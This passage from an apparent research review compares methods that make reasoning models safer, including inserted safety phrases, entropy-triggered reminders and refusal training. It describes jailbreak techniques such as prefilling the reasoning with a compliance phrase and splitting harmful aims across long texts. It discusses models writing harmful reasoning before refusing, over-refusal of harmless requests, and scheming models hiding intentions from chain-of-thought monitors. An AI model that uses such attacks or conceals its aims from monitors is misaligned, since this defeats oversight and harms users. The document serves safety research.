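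People who run an open model on their own hardware can add primers and reminders, as can companies that host models for others. Users of closed models usually can't. In March 2025, Wu and colleagues wrote that most providers did not let customers intervene in the reasoning, and warned that offering this access could help attackers. For example, Jeung and colleagues tested SafePath against a "prefilling" attack that primes the model to comply by starting the think block with "Okay, let's provide clear instructions to assist the user". Someone who downloads an open model can also leave out the safety phrase, so the technique only protects services whose operators control the software.

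### Emptying, shortening and prolonging the reasoning

The SafeChain paper (Jiang et al.) tests three such controls on distilled R1 models. ZeroThink gives the model an empty, already closed think block, so it has to answer at once. LessThink fills the block with one sentence: "Okay, the user ask for this, I can answer it without thinking much." MoreThink extends the reasoning by deleting the closing tag whenever the model tries to end the think block, and it may add a word such as "Wait". It stops after ten deletions or when the trace reaches 10,000 tokens.

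The table gives the percentage of responses that Llama-Guard judged safe.

| Control | R1-1.5B, StrongReject | R1-1.5B, WildJailbreak | R1-7B, StrongReject | R1-7B, WildJailbreak | R1-70B, StrongReject | R1-70B, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 48.8 | 36.4 | 49.6 | 55.3 | 67.2 |
| ZeroThink | 95.2 | 92.8 | 99.7 | 89.2 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| LessThink | 71.2 | 68.4 | 94.2 | 64.0 | 99.7 | 94.8 |
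| MoreThink | 31.0 | 61.2 | 42.2 | 52.0 | 86.9 | 73.6 |

With ZeroThink, R1-7B gave only one unsafe response to the 310 StrongReject requests. LessThink also worked well on these plain requests. The sentence it adds encourages answering rather than caution, so the benefit must come from cutting the reasoning short. LessThink was much weaker against jailbreaks on the small models.

MoreThink helped large models with plainly harmful requests, adding 32 points on StrongReject for R1-70B compared with 6 for R1-7B. On WildJailbreak, it added 2 to 6 points for models of 7B and larger, mostly within sampling error. A large model may notice the harm in a plain request when it looks again, while a jailbreak still hides it. When Ri and colleagues forced four newer models to reason past their natural stopping point, the outcome set by the early reasoning still tended to persist.

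### The SafePath primer without training

Jeung's group compared ZeroThink and LessThink with an untrained version of SafePath that inserts "Let's think about safety first" at the start of every think block. The reasoning score in the table is the average of AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. The harmful score is the average of StrongReject and BeaverTails, and lower is better.

| Distilled R1 model | Reasoning, no phrase | Reasoning, primer | Reasoning, LessThink | Reasoning, ZeroThink | Harmful, no phrase | Harmful, primer | Harmful, LessThink | Harmful, ZeroThink |
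|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 52.2 | 49.5 | 37.8 | 37.0 | 55.0 | 38.9 | 34.8 | 6.9 |
| 7B | 65.3 | 64.7 | 40.8 | 47.3 | 45.3 | 18.5 | 15.2 | 4.3 |
| 8B | 62.7 | 62.2 | 36.6 | 57.2 | 36.8 | 15.3 | 10.2 | 4.1 |
| 14B | 75.6 | 76.1 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 32.9 | 13.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 32B | 74.9 | 74.1 | 49.9 | 55.2 | 25.9 | 11.8 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

In the 32B model, the primer more than halved the harmful score and lowered the average reasoning score by less than a point. ZeroThink cut the harmful score by almost 90% but lowered the reasoning score by 20 points. The loss is largest on problems that need long reasoning. For example, the 14B model solved 4 AIME problems with ZeroThink instead of 21. LessThink is hard to recommend because it left every model more harmful than ZeroThink did, and its reasoning scores were never more than 2 points higher.

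With the primer, the 8B model's MATH-500 score fell from 90.4% to 80.6%, a loss of 49 problems and more than four standard errors. Its average across benchmarks barely moved because it also answered 16 more GPQA questions correctly, a gain that could well be chance. The same model scored 86.2% on MATH-500 with ZeroThink, so the primer lowered its score more than removing the reasoning altogether. The other models lost between 0.2 and 4.6 points on MATH-500.

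Training on the primer works better than inserting it. Trained SafePath lowered the average harmful score to 11.6 on the 7B model and 3.9 on the 8B model, compared with 18.5 and 15.3 when the primer was inserted without training. The trained 8B model also scored higher on MATH-500, at 84.0%, and wrote the primer on only some of the math problems.

Jeung and colleagues then tested a reminder at the end of reasoning, appending "Wait, lastly we need to think about safety" to the think block after the 7B and 8B models had finished. Harmful scores on StrongReject were 30.4 and 18.1 points higher than with the primer at the start. If the primer-first scores are the 14.8 and 9.8 from the main comparison, the closing phrase left the models at about 45 and 28. They had scored 49.2 and 37.3 without any phrase, so the late reminder had little effect. The two phrases also differ in wording, but the gap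 on the 7B model is too large for that to be the obvious explanation.

### An opening sentence that doesn't mention safety

For their safety experiment, Wu and colleagues used a different opening: "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant." They gave three distilled R1 models the 200 harmful and 250 harmless requests in XSTest, and GPT-4o mini classified each response as compliance or refusal. Without the sentence, the models refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests and complied with almost all the harmless ones. Adding it raised refusals of harmful requests by more than 40 percentage points on every model. Compliance with harmless requests fell by less than 2 percentage points on the 14B and 32B models and by more on the 7B model.

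Even after a gain of that size, the model complied with many harmful requests. The best combination on the 32B model added a prompt instruction to put safety above other goals. With this combination, the model refused about 75% of the harmful requests and complied with about 95% of the harmless ones, similar to GPT-4o.

The sentence doesn't mention danger, but it is almost identical to the opening of the default safety prompt for Llama 2, an earlier chat model from Meta. It may work because R1 and its distilled versions have seen text in which those words come before careful answers. Wu's group instead emphasises the sentence's position. They examined the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, and found that the reasoning depended mainly on its own earlier text and much less on the user's prompt. An instruction inside the think block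 would then have more influence than the same instruction in the prompt.

They also varied the design on the 32B model. Inserting the sentence in the middle or at the end of the reasoning worked less well than inserting it at the start, which agrees with Jeung's placement test. A longer, more detailed safety instruction produced more refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Addressing the model as "you" instead of writing "I" made almost no difference.

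### SafeRemind and the entropy trigger

A phrase at the start of every think block also affects requests that don't need it. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, tried to insert one only when it would matter. Their method, SafeRemind, uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Here *p_v* is the probability of token *v*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If one token has probability 1, *H* is zero. With natural logarithms and only two possible tokens, *H* is 0.69 for an even split and 0.50 for an 80–20 split.

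SafeRemind calculates the entropy at the end of each line of the trace and inserts a reminder if the value is below 0.5, at most once per response. Low entropy means the model is confident, and Kim and colleagues argue that a confident model has committed to a course and is unlikely to reconsider without a prompt.

They based this on R1-7B's responses to the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors, of which 87 were usable. GPT-4.1 labelled each paragraph of reasoning as harmful, safe, neutral, or a question about whether the request was acceptable. These questions made up 15% of the paragraphs in traces that led to safe answers and 4% in those that led to unsafe ones. Entropy averaged 1.30 just before a question and 1.45 to 1.55 just before the other kinds of paragraph.

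This is weak support for the trigger. The difference in entropy is modest, and all four averages are far above the threshold of 0.5. Entropy at the end of a line also measures how certain the model is about the next word, not about whether to comply. A model may be confident just because the next paragraph has one natural opening. Inserting the same reminder at a random line break would show whether the entropy matters.

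SafeRemind's reminder is much longer than SafePath's eight tokens. It starts with "Wait, is this request potentially harmful?" and lists 14 kinds of harm, from violent crime to fake news, that the model must not respond to. It ends with a warning that adding a disclaimer may not be enough, because the researchers had seen R1 models recognise content as harmful and then provide it anyway, with a disclaimer. The list closely matches the 14 categories used by Llama-Guard, which was also the main judge. This overlap could favour SafeRemind over methods that define harm differently.

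With SafeRemind, the share of R1-7B's answers that Llama-Guard 3 marked safe rose from 53% to 90% on JBB-Behaviors and from 45% to 90.5% on HarmBench. R1-7B trained on SafeChain reached 74% and 70%. With SafeRemind, R1-8B's share rose from 67% to 98% on JBB-Behaviors. R1-7B with SafeRemind also scored at least 88% under four kinds of jailbreak, but the researchers had developed those jailbreaks against the model without the reminder. An attacker who knew about the reminder could look for wording that worked despite it.

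R1-7B's reasoning accuracy fell slightly, from 88.4% to 86.2% on MATH-500 and from 39.9% to 37.4% on GPQA. Both changes are within sampling error. But these tests allowed at most 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so they provide little evidence about problems that need longer traces.

Refusals of XSTest's harmless requests rose from 4.4% to 19.2%. The true increase may be smaller, because any response containing a word such as "illegal" or "unethical" counts as a refusal, even if it also answers the question. The SafeChain model's rate was 4.0% by the same measure.

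### What a trigger saves

To compare triggered and fixed insertion, Kim and colleagues also placed the reminder at a set position for every request: in the prompt, in the think block, or in the answer. All figures are percentages for R1-7B.

| Where the reminder goes | JBB-Behaviors, safe | Harmless XSTest requests refused | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 53.0 | 4.4 | 88.4 |
| Prompt, always | 86.0 | 29.2 | 63.2 |
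| Think block, always | 100.0 | 31.6 | 79.6 |
| Answer, always | 99.0 | 23.6 | 74.4 |
| Think block, when entropy is low | 90.0 | 19.2 | 86.2 |

In the think block, the triggered reminder caused 12 points less over-refusal than the fixed one and 7 points less loss on MATH-500, but ten more of the 100 harmful requests led to unsafe answers. (The paper's text gives a 14-point mathematics loss for the fixed reminder in the think block, but the table lists that loss under the answer position and gives 8.8 points for the think block.) Allowing up to four triggered reminders raised the safety score to 97%, but also raised refusals of harmless requests to 24.4%. The operator can therefore choose a balance, but more safety still brings more over-refusal.

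Fixed insertion does not have to lower math scores this much. SafePath's short primer was also present on every problem, yet it lowered the same model's MATH-500 score by only 0.2 points in Jeung's test. The settings differed, but much of the 8.8-point loss probably comes from inserting a long list of crimes and a command not to respond into the model's working on a math problem. A trigger is most useful when the inserted text is this disruptive.

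Ri's group tested both methods on the same four models and difficult harmful requests they had used for STAR-1 and R1-Act, along with 2,885 harmless requests. They measured compliance and refusal with a panel of four safety judges.

| Model | Complied, no phrase | Complied, SafePath primer | Complied, SafeRemind | Harmless refused, no phrase | Harmless refused, SafePath primer | Harmless refused, SafeRemind |
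|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 | 68.2 | 80.8 | 6.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 | 30.7 | 32.5 | 21.2 | 49.1 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 | 31.9 | 33.3 | 38.5 | 71.9 | 70.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 44.9 | 48.8 | 49.2 |

The low-entropy trigger made little difference on Olmo, Phi-4 and GPT-OSS, where SafeRemind's results are within about 4 points of the fixed primer's on both measures. If nearly every trace has low entropy somewhere, the trigger will fire on nearly every request, and SafeRemind will in effect be a fixed reminder added a little later than the primer.

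Both methods also worked poorly on Phi-4-Reasoning. The primer stopped the model from complying with 15% of the harmful requests but made it refuse another 33% of the harmless ones. Jeung's results for the untrained primer include no over-refusal test, so they could not have shown this problem.

A trigger could respond to harm instead of confidence. SafeThink, introduced in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), uses a separate model to score the safety of each reasoning step. If the score falls below a threshold, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and generates a new one. The researchers tested it on models that reason about images as well as text. On one set of jailbreaks, it reduced the success rate of attacks against R1-Onevision from 69.1% to 5.7%. Accuracy on MathVista, a test of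 mathematics with images, fell from 65.2% to 65.0%.

This trigger should leave most harmless requests unaffected if the scorer can recognise them, but the operator has to run a second model throughout the reasoning. The results may also be somewhat inflated, because Ghosal and colleagues chose the phrase using 500 examples from the same four jailbreak collections they tested it on.

### Why an inserted phrase may not work

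An inserted phrase makes some continuations more likely but doesn't guarantee any. Every later token also depends on the user's request and on the reasoning that follows the phrase, which may be a hundred times as long as the phrase itself. In SafePath's toxic-gas example, the model first took safety to mean good ventilation, and slightly different wording might have led it to describe the procedure with safety precautions.

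Timing also matters, since the model may already have settled on an outcome. Ri's group sampled eight traces for each request, cut each one off after a fifth of its length, and generated eight answers from that point. They measured disagreement among the answers as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of refusals, so an even split gives 1. The average was below 0.2 for all four models, and 0.2 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5. If the first fifth of the reasoning nearly fixes the result, a mild suggestion at the end can do little to change it.

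SafeThink's results fit this pattern. Allowing the phrase only in the first three reasoning steps sharply reduced attack success, and later insertions added little. Phrases that mentioned safety redirected harmful reasoning, but "Wait, think again" did not.

A late insertion can still work if it is forceful enough. SafeRemind's long reminder made 99% of the answers to harmful requests safe even when it was inserted in the answer, after all the reasoning. The reminder is an instruction not to respond, whereas Jeung's closing phrase only mentions safety. The reminder also made R1-7B refuse 9.2% of MATH-500 problems, none of which it had refused before.

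Kim's group had R1-7B write its own reminder for each harmful request and inserted it in place of the fixed, standard one. This was less effective, with a safety score of 68% on JBB-Behaviors, compared with 90% for the standard reminder. The model's reminders were often ambiguous, which the researchers attribute to the harmful request influencing the wording.

An added phrase may change the outcome without making the model consider the request more carefully. Ri's group had three language models label each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral, and counted how often a trace switched sides. The SafePath primer lowered the average number of switches per trace on all four models tested, for example from 0.66 to 0.12 on Phi-4-Reasoning and from 1.20 to 0.72 on Qwen3-8B. Refusals of harmless requests also rose on all four, so the primer seems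 to have pushed the models towards refusing in general, rather than just helping them reach the right decision sooner.

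## Whether the reasoning decides the answer's safety

Safe-reasoning datasets and safety primers assume that safer reasoning leads to safer answers. This assumption needs testing, because a primer can make a model refuse more often without making it reason more carefully about the request. Experiments suggest that the start of the trace often has a large effect on the answer's safety and the rest has less, though this varies between models.

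### Safe traces and unsafe answers

Jiang and colleagues split the responses of the R1 models, from 1.5B to the full-sized R1, into reasoning traces and answers. They then used Llama-Guard to classify the safety of each part separately.

| Trace and answer | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Safe trace, unsafe answer | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Unsafe trace, safe answer | 22.4% | 8.1% |
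| Both unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

On StrongReject, 4% of the answers that followed a safe trace were unsafe, compared with 61% of those that followed an unsafe trace. On WildJailbreak, the figures were 12% and 82%. A safe answer is therefore more likely after a safe trace, but the table can't show that the trace causes it. A request that the model easily recognises as harmful may lead to both a careful trace and a refusal. Llama-Guard also disagreed with human labels about 12% of the time in the pilot, so labelling errors could account for much of the 1.7%.

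Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, compared traces and answers on a larger scale. They gave 15 models about 41,000 prompts each. Two language models scored every trace and answer from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe violation) on twenty principles, such as privacy, child safety and legal compliance. If either part had an average score of 4 or more on any principle, the researchers counted that part as harmful. This gave them three types of failure:

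| Type | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Harmful | Harmful |
| Leak | Harmful | Not harmful |
| Escape | Not harmful | Harmful |

In one published leak, a user asks how to poison someone's food. The trace covers dosage and ways to hide the taste, but the answer is a refusal. Anyone who can read the trace still gets the harmful material. By the same definitions, SafeChain's 22.4% are leaks and its 1.7% are escapes.

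Traces scored worse than answers on average in all 15 models, but the largest gap, for Gemini-Pro-3.1, was only 0.028 points on the five-point scale. The average covers twenty principles and many mild prompts, so the gap could be small even if some cases were serious. The same gap would appear if one response in seven had a trace that scored 5 on a single principle and an answer that scored 1. Small differences across many responses could also produce it. Traces also tend to be long, so a judge has more text to object to.

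### Predicting refusal from the first token

Ri and colleagues asked how much of the outcome they could predict before the model had written any visible reasoning. At each token, a model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that it uses to predict the next token. The researchers took the hidden state at the first token of the trace, compressed it to 100 numbers, and trained a probe on it. A probe is a simple classifier that looks for information in a model's hidden states without changing the model. If *h*₀ is the compressed state, the probe learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* in

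$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sigma(w \cdot h_0 + b)$$

where *σ* converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The researchers used the same four models, harmful requests and panel of safety judges as in their tests of primers, but a larger set of 6,750 harmless requests. They used one response to each request, and always tested the probe on responses that were not in its training data.

Ri and colleagues measured the probe's success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliant response. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They report an AUROC of at least 0.85 in their ICML 2026 abstract and a range of 0.84 to 0.95 in the full paper from June. A similar classifier that saw only the first word of the trace did little better than chance,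 so the information was in the hidden state and not in the word.

The probe's success doesn't prove that the model has already decided, because the hidden state also contains information about the request, and harmful requests differ in ways that affect refusal. A useful control would be a separate classifier given only the request. If it predicted refusals equally well, the probe's success might only reflect that some requests are easier to recognise as harmful than others. With one response per request, the probe also can't show whether a different trace would have changed the outcome.

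### Whether later reasoning changes the outcome

Ri and colleagues therefore also tested the reasoning directly. In their cut-trace experiment, answers generated after a fifth of the reasoning mostly agreed with one another. This agreement doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning has no effect, because the answers could all be refusals at that point and all be compliant after the full trace. Longer reasoning tended to make most of the models more compliant.

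The researchers next compared 32 responses to each request with reasoning switched on and 32 with it off. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. Reasoning made Qwen3, Olmo and Phi-4 more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests, and it made GPT-OSS refuse more of both.

In another experiment, the researchers used the same kind of sentence labels as in their primer tests and found that between 15% and 34% of the traces for 500 requests switched between refusal and compliance at least once. For each switch, they generated 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the answers, and about three-quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already agreed.

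The remaining switches are evidence against the idea that traces only justify a decision made earlier. When a switch had a significant effect, it moved the answers in the direction its wording suggested 87% to 98% of the time. Useful deliberation occurs in these models but is uncommon.

### Different traces for the same request

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) separated the effect of the trace from that of the request. They gave 1,946 harmful or borderline requests to R1-7B, R1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model wrote five traces per request and five answers per trace, and a judge scored each answer's compliance from 0 to 1.

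Suppose all the answers from one trace score 0 and all the answers from another score 1. The standard deviation is then zero within each trace but 0.5 for the request as a whole, so the choice of trace explains all the variation. Real requests often showed this pattern to some degree, which means the request alone did not determine those scores. Fixing the trace greatly reduced the variation in all four models, and in GPT-OSS the average standard deviation fell to 0.003.

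One experiment examined where in the trace the outcome formed, using 32 requests whose results depended strongly on the trace. It kept progressively more of each trace and regenerated the rest ten times. In R1-8B, most of the variation in outcomes disappeared early, often after one sentence. In GPT-OSS, it fell gradually. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS with deliberative alignment, which may have taught it to use more of the trace, but the models differ in many other ways.

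Small changes to the opening sentence could greatly change R1-8B's compliance. For a request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.00 when the opening included "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" and 0.98 when it included "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft". The same sentences gave scores of 0.13 and 1.00 on R1-7B. Treating the question as someone else's doesn't fully explain the refusals, because another opening that began "I'm trying to figure out" scored only 0.18 on R1-8B.

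These results are compatible with those of Ri and colleagues, because most requests can have predictable outcomes while a minority depend on how the trace happens to start. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately chose requests from that minority to locate the decision, so their experiment gives little evidence of how common such requests are.

The end of the reasoning trace may also affect whether the answer is safe. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to follow the refusal signal through the trace. In models with poor safety scores, the signal stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply at its end. Safer models showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short reduced the drop and produced more refusals. A safe start to the reasoning may therefore not be enough for a model with weak safety training.

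### Refusing before the reasoning starts

Chen and colleagues found much larger effects from switching reasoning off than Ri and colleagues did. The safety figures in the table are the percentages of harmful requests the model failed to refuse, so lower is better.

| Distilled R1 model | StrongReject, reasoning on | StrongReject, off | WildJailbreak, on | WildJailbreak, off | AIME 2024, on | AIME 2024, off |
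|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.9 | 3.1 | 79.6 | 24.8 | 50.0 | 19.3 |
| 8B | 32.3 | 3.6 | 71.1 | 27.0 | 40.0 | 14.0 |
| 14B | 53.7 | 0.5 | 66.8 | 14.5 | 56.7 | 21.1 |

They conclude that safety declines only when the model reasons. This agrees with SafeChain's ZeroThink results, but "only" is too strong, because with reasoning off, the models still failed to refuse 15% to 27% of the jailbreaks.

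The choice of models probably explains much of the difference between the two groups, since WildJailbreak also supplied most of Ri's harmful requests. Distilled R1 models often start their reasoning by taking on the user's problem, and switching reasoning off removes that opening. In one example from Chen's paper, the trace about a phishing email starts with "Okay, so I need to figure out how", and the model then complies.

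It also removes the benefit of reasoning in mathematics, so Chen and colleagues developed PreSafe, which trains a model to decide whether to refuse before it writes a reasoning trace. They first collected refusals and compliant answers from safer models, including R1-7B with its reasoning turned off. They used these decisions to train a classifier based on BERT, a small language model, to estimate the probability *p′* that a request should be refused. GPT-5 wrote the training requests, about 5,000 harmful ones disguised in various ways and 3,000 harmless ones.

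During fine-tuning, a small added layer reads the reasoning model's hidden states for the request and makes its own estimate, *p*. For *M* requests, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \frac{0.5}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[p'_j \log p_j + (1-p'_j)\log(1-p_j)\right]$$

The first term trains the model to imitate an immediate refusal for each harmful request and a full reasoning trace and answer for each harmless one. The second term is smallest when the two estimates agree. It also trains the reasoning model, through the added layer, to represent harmfulness more clearly before it starts to write. The researchers then discard the added layer and the classifier.

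| R1-7B | StrongReject, not refused | WildJailbreak, not refused | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 66.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 | 42.2 | 50.0 |
| SafeChain | 45.2 | 48.0 | 90.2 | 46.1 | 46.7 |
| SafePath | 25.6 | 32.8 | 90.4 | 42.1 | 48.8 |
| PreSafe without the added layer | 11.2 | 53.6 | – | – | – |
| PreSafe | 5.4 | 18.8 | 90.7 | 46.3 | 46.0 |

Across six models, PreSafe cut the rate of unrefused requests to 3–7% on StrongReject and 14–25% on WildJailbreak. Training the models to imitate immediate refusals, without the added layer, produced most of the gain on plain requests but little of it on jailbreaks.

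A model therefore does not need safe reasoning to give a safe answer, at least when the right answer is a refusal. Training on immediate refusals also need not harm the model's mathematical ability. DirectRefusal's examples badly harmed it in earlier experiments, but that dataset had no harmless examples to keep the model reasoning at length. PreSafe has 3,000 harmless examples, and its use of LoRA may also have limited the damage.

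PreSafe training also increased over-refusal. R1-7B refused 4.0% of 500 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset before the training and 11.4% after it. Unlike XSTest's prompts, these instructions were not chosen to look dangerous, so refusing one in nine is a serious loss of usefulness.

### SafeKey and the sentence that settles the response

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SafeKey*, place the decision slightly later than PreSafe does. They noticed that R1 models usually restate the request and then write what the paper calls the key sentence, which indicates what will follow. "Hmm, this is concerning" tends to lead to a refusal, while "First, I need to think about" followed by the topic tends to lead to compliance.

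To check the pattern, they read 30 responses from R1-8B and 30 from the same model trained on STAR-1. The key sentence indicated whether the whole response was safe in 26 of the R1-8B responses and all 30 from the STAR-1 model. With samples this small, the true rate for R1-8B could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%.

They also found that models often fail to use their own restatement of a request. They collected 148 restatements from jailbreaks that had succeeded against the STAR-1 model and asked the same model to judge each request from the restatement alone. It called 80.4% of the requests unsafe. But every request in the sample was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. STAR-1 makes models overcautious, which may have inflated the result.

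SafeKey adds two terms to the ordinary fine-tuning loss for the last 40% of training. For the first term, small added layers use the model's hidden states for the request and its restatement to predict whether the request is harmful. For the second, the model writes the key sentence without seeing the request, so it must rely on the restatement. The comparison below uses STAR-1's 1,000 harmful and 915 harmless examples, with and without the new terms. The harmful rate is the share of responses that GPT-4o gave the worst of five grades, averaged over six tests.

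| Distilled R1 model | Harmful, before | Harmful, STAR-1 | Harmful, SafeKey | XSTest not over-refused, before | XSTest, STAR-1 | XSTest, SafeKey | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, STAR-1 | MATH-500, SafeKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 51.9 | 25.6 | 17.8 | 94.4 | 77.2 | 70.4 | 85.6 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| 8B | 49.5 | 23.2 | 16.3 | 96.8 | 82.6 | 78.2 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 80.0 |
| 14B | 36.9 | 17.6 | 11.1 | 97.4 | 87.4 | 83.2 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 89.8 |

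The new terms cut harmful responses by about a third without clearly hurting mathematics performance, but they lowered the XSTest score by another 4 to 7 points. Most of the safety gain came from the term for predicting harm from hidden states. On the 7B model, this term alone lowered the harmful rate from 25.6% to 18.5%, while hiding the request lowered it only to 24.8%. PreSafe's added layer works in much the same way, so two groups have independently found that training the hidden states early in a response helps against jailbreaks.

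### Whole traces or first words

The experiments have different implications for methods that train a model on whole traces, such as STAR-1, and for those that supply only the first words, such as SafePath.

| Evidence | For training on whole traces | For supplying the first words |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks, where a harmful trace precedes a refusal | Useful if users or logs can see the trace | Leaves most of the visible text untrained |
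| First-token probe | Much of the trace may have little effect on refusal | The hidden state may need training even before the first word |
| Opening sentences in R1-8B | Only a small part of each example may matter | Could be enough for many borderline requests |
| Gradual decisions in GPT-OSS | Later sentences need good examples too | May leave too much undecided |
| Drop in the refusal signal at the end | Examples should include the step from trace to answer | A good start may not last |
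| PreSafe | Harmful requests may need no trace | Words may be unnecessary if the hidden state carries the decision |
| SafeKey | The sentence after the restatement deserves extra weight | A primer before the restatement may come too early |

Ordinary imitation training spreads its loss over every token, and a key sentence of 20 tokens makes up only about 6% of a typical STAR-1 example. If that sentence largely determines whether the answer is safe, most of the loss comes from tokens that have less effect on safety. This would help explain why training on SafePath's primer alone made distilled R1 models much safer.

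The rest of the trace is still useful. Small reasoning models were much less safe when Wang and colleagues trained them on STAR-1 without its traces. A full trace can also show a model how to keep reasoning, which matters for the safety tax even if it has little effect on refusal.

Training can change how well the first token predicts the answer's safety. When Ri and colleagues repeated their probe on models trained with STAR-1 or SafeKey, its AUROC fell by an average of 0.11, while the number of switches that affected the answer stayed about the same. After training with ThinkSafe, which uses traces the model wrote itself, the AUROC held steady but those switches became rarer. Traces from other models may leave more of the decision to the written reasoning, or they may simply disturb the hidden states that the probe reads.

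For distilled R1 models, the evidence supports focusing on the start of the response. The evidence is much weaker for models such as GPT-OSS, where refusals form gradually and both STAR-1 and SafeKey greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in Ri's tests.

### Whether training on safe traces makes monitoring harder

Developers also read traces to catch bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Training a model to produce safe-looking traces could teach it to leave out such intentions while still acting on them.

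OpenAI aims to avoid grading chain-of-thought (CoT) traces during reinforcement learning, as in deliberative alignment. It repeats its concern about misleading reasoning in the post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*.

Keeping reasoning traces out of grading is hard in practice. Automated graders accidentally had access to traces in some training runs for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI examined whether this had damaged monitorability. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an outside reviewer, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

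The objection applies less strongly to fine-tuning by imitation. The log-probability of each example splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi_\theta(r, a \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(r \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, r)$$

Imitation trains the model to write a safe-looking trace *r*, which puts direct pressure on the trace's appearance, and to follow that trace with the safe answer *a*. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on responses it generates itself, and can reward a harmless-looking trace whatever else the model does. Concealment can be discovered and reinforced this way, but not through imitation, and a well-filtered dataset contains no safe traces that lead to harmful answers.

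Some methods fall between the two. ThinkSafe filters the model's own responses, which resembles one round of reinforcement learning with a judge, though the pressure is mild because the filter removed few responses. RAPO, by Wei and colleagues, directly rewards suitable safety reasoning during reinforcement learning, so the objection fully applies.

Even training by imitation can weaken a trace as evidence. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training o3 to reason about a written policy against scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests. The researchers acknowledge that these results depend on being able to read and trust the model's reasoning. But the training had taught the model to reason about the policy, so its traces were no longer fully independent evidence of its aims.

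A direct test of safe-reasoning datasets would measure what share of unsafe answers follow safe-looking traces, before and after fine-tuning. If that share rises, a monitor that reads only the trace will miss a larger fraction of unsafe answers, even if their total number falls.

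## Whether learned safe reasoning holds on unfamiliar requests

Researchers often draw their training and test requests from the same few collections, so a model can score well by recognising the style of those requests without recognising the harm in them. In February 2026, an independent group tested SafePath and STAR-1 on requests whose harmful aim the model had to infer, and both did much worse than on plain requests. Other groups have proposed addressing this kind of weakness by training models to correct their own mistakes, to judge answers, or to earn rewards for careful reasoning.

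### Harmful aims scattered through a long text

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split each of 100 plainly harmful requests into two, three or four pieces, none of which stated the whole aim. They scattered the pieces through long passages from books and always ended with the same neutral question, so the model being tested had to infer the aim before judging it. In a control condition, the text contained the original request word for word.

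A judge scored each response against the original request from 1 to 5. Only a 5, meaning the response fulfilled the harmful aim, counted as unsafe. The table shows the percentage of safe responses from three versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (R1-7B), along with refusals of XSTest's harmless requests.

| R1-7B | No safety training | SafePath | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, aim stated outright | 72.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
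| Safe, aim in two pieces | 29.0 | 78.0 | 56.0 |
| Safe, aim in three pieces | 26.3 | 84.0 | 52.0 |
| Safe, aim in four pieces | 47.5 | 85.0 | 57.0 |
| Safe, average when inferred | 34.2 | 82.3 | 55.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 1.6 | 41.2 | 36.4 |

Both trained models gave only safe responses when the text stated the aim. When the models had to infer the aim, 66% of the base model's responses were unsafe, compared with 45% of STAR-1's and 18% of SafePath's.

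The base model scored as safer with four pieces than with two, although four are harder to put together. It probably failed to work out some of the aims, and this scoring counts a failure to understand as safe. The true gap in safety between stated and inferred aims may therefore be wider than the table shows.

SafePath's refusal rate adds a measurement missing from the paper's main results. It suggests that training the 7B model on harmful requests alone also made it wary of many harmless ones. STAR-1's rate is close to the 33% and 34% that two other groups measured for the same model.

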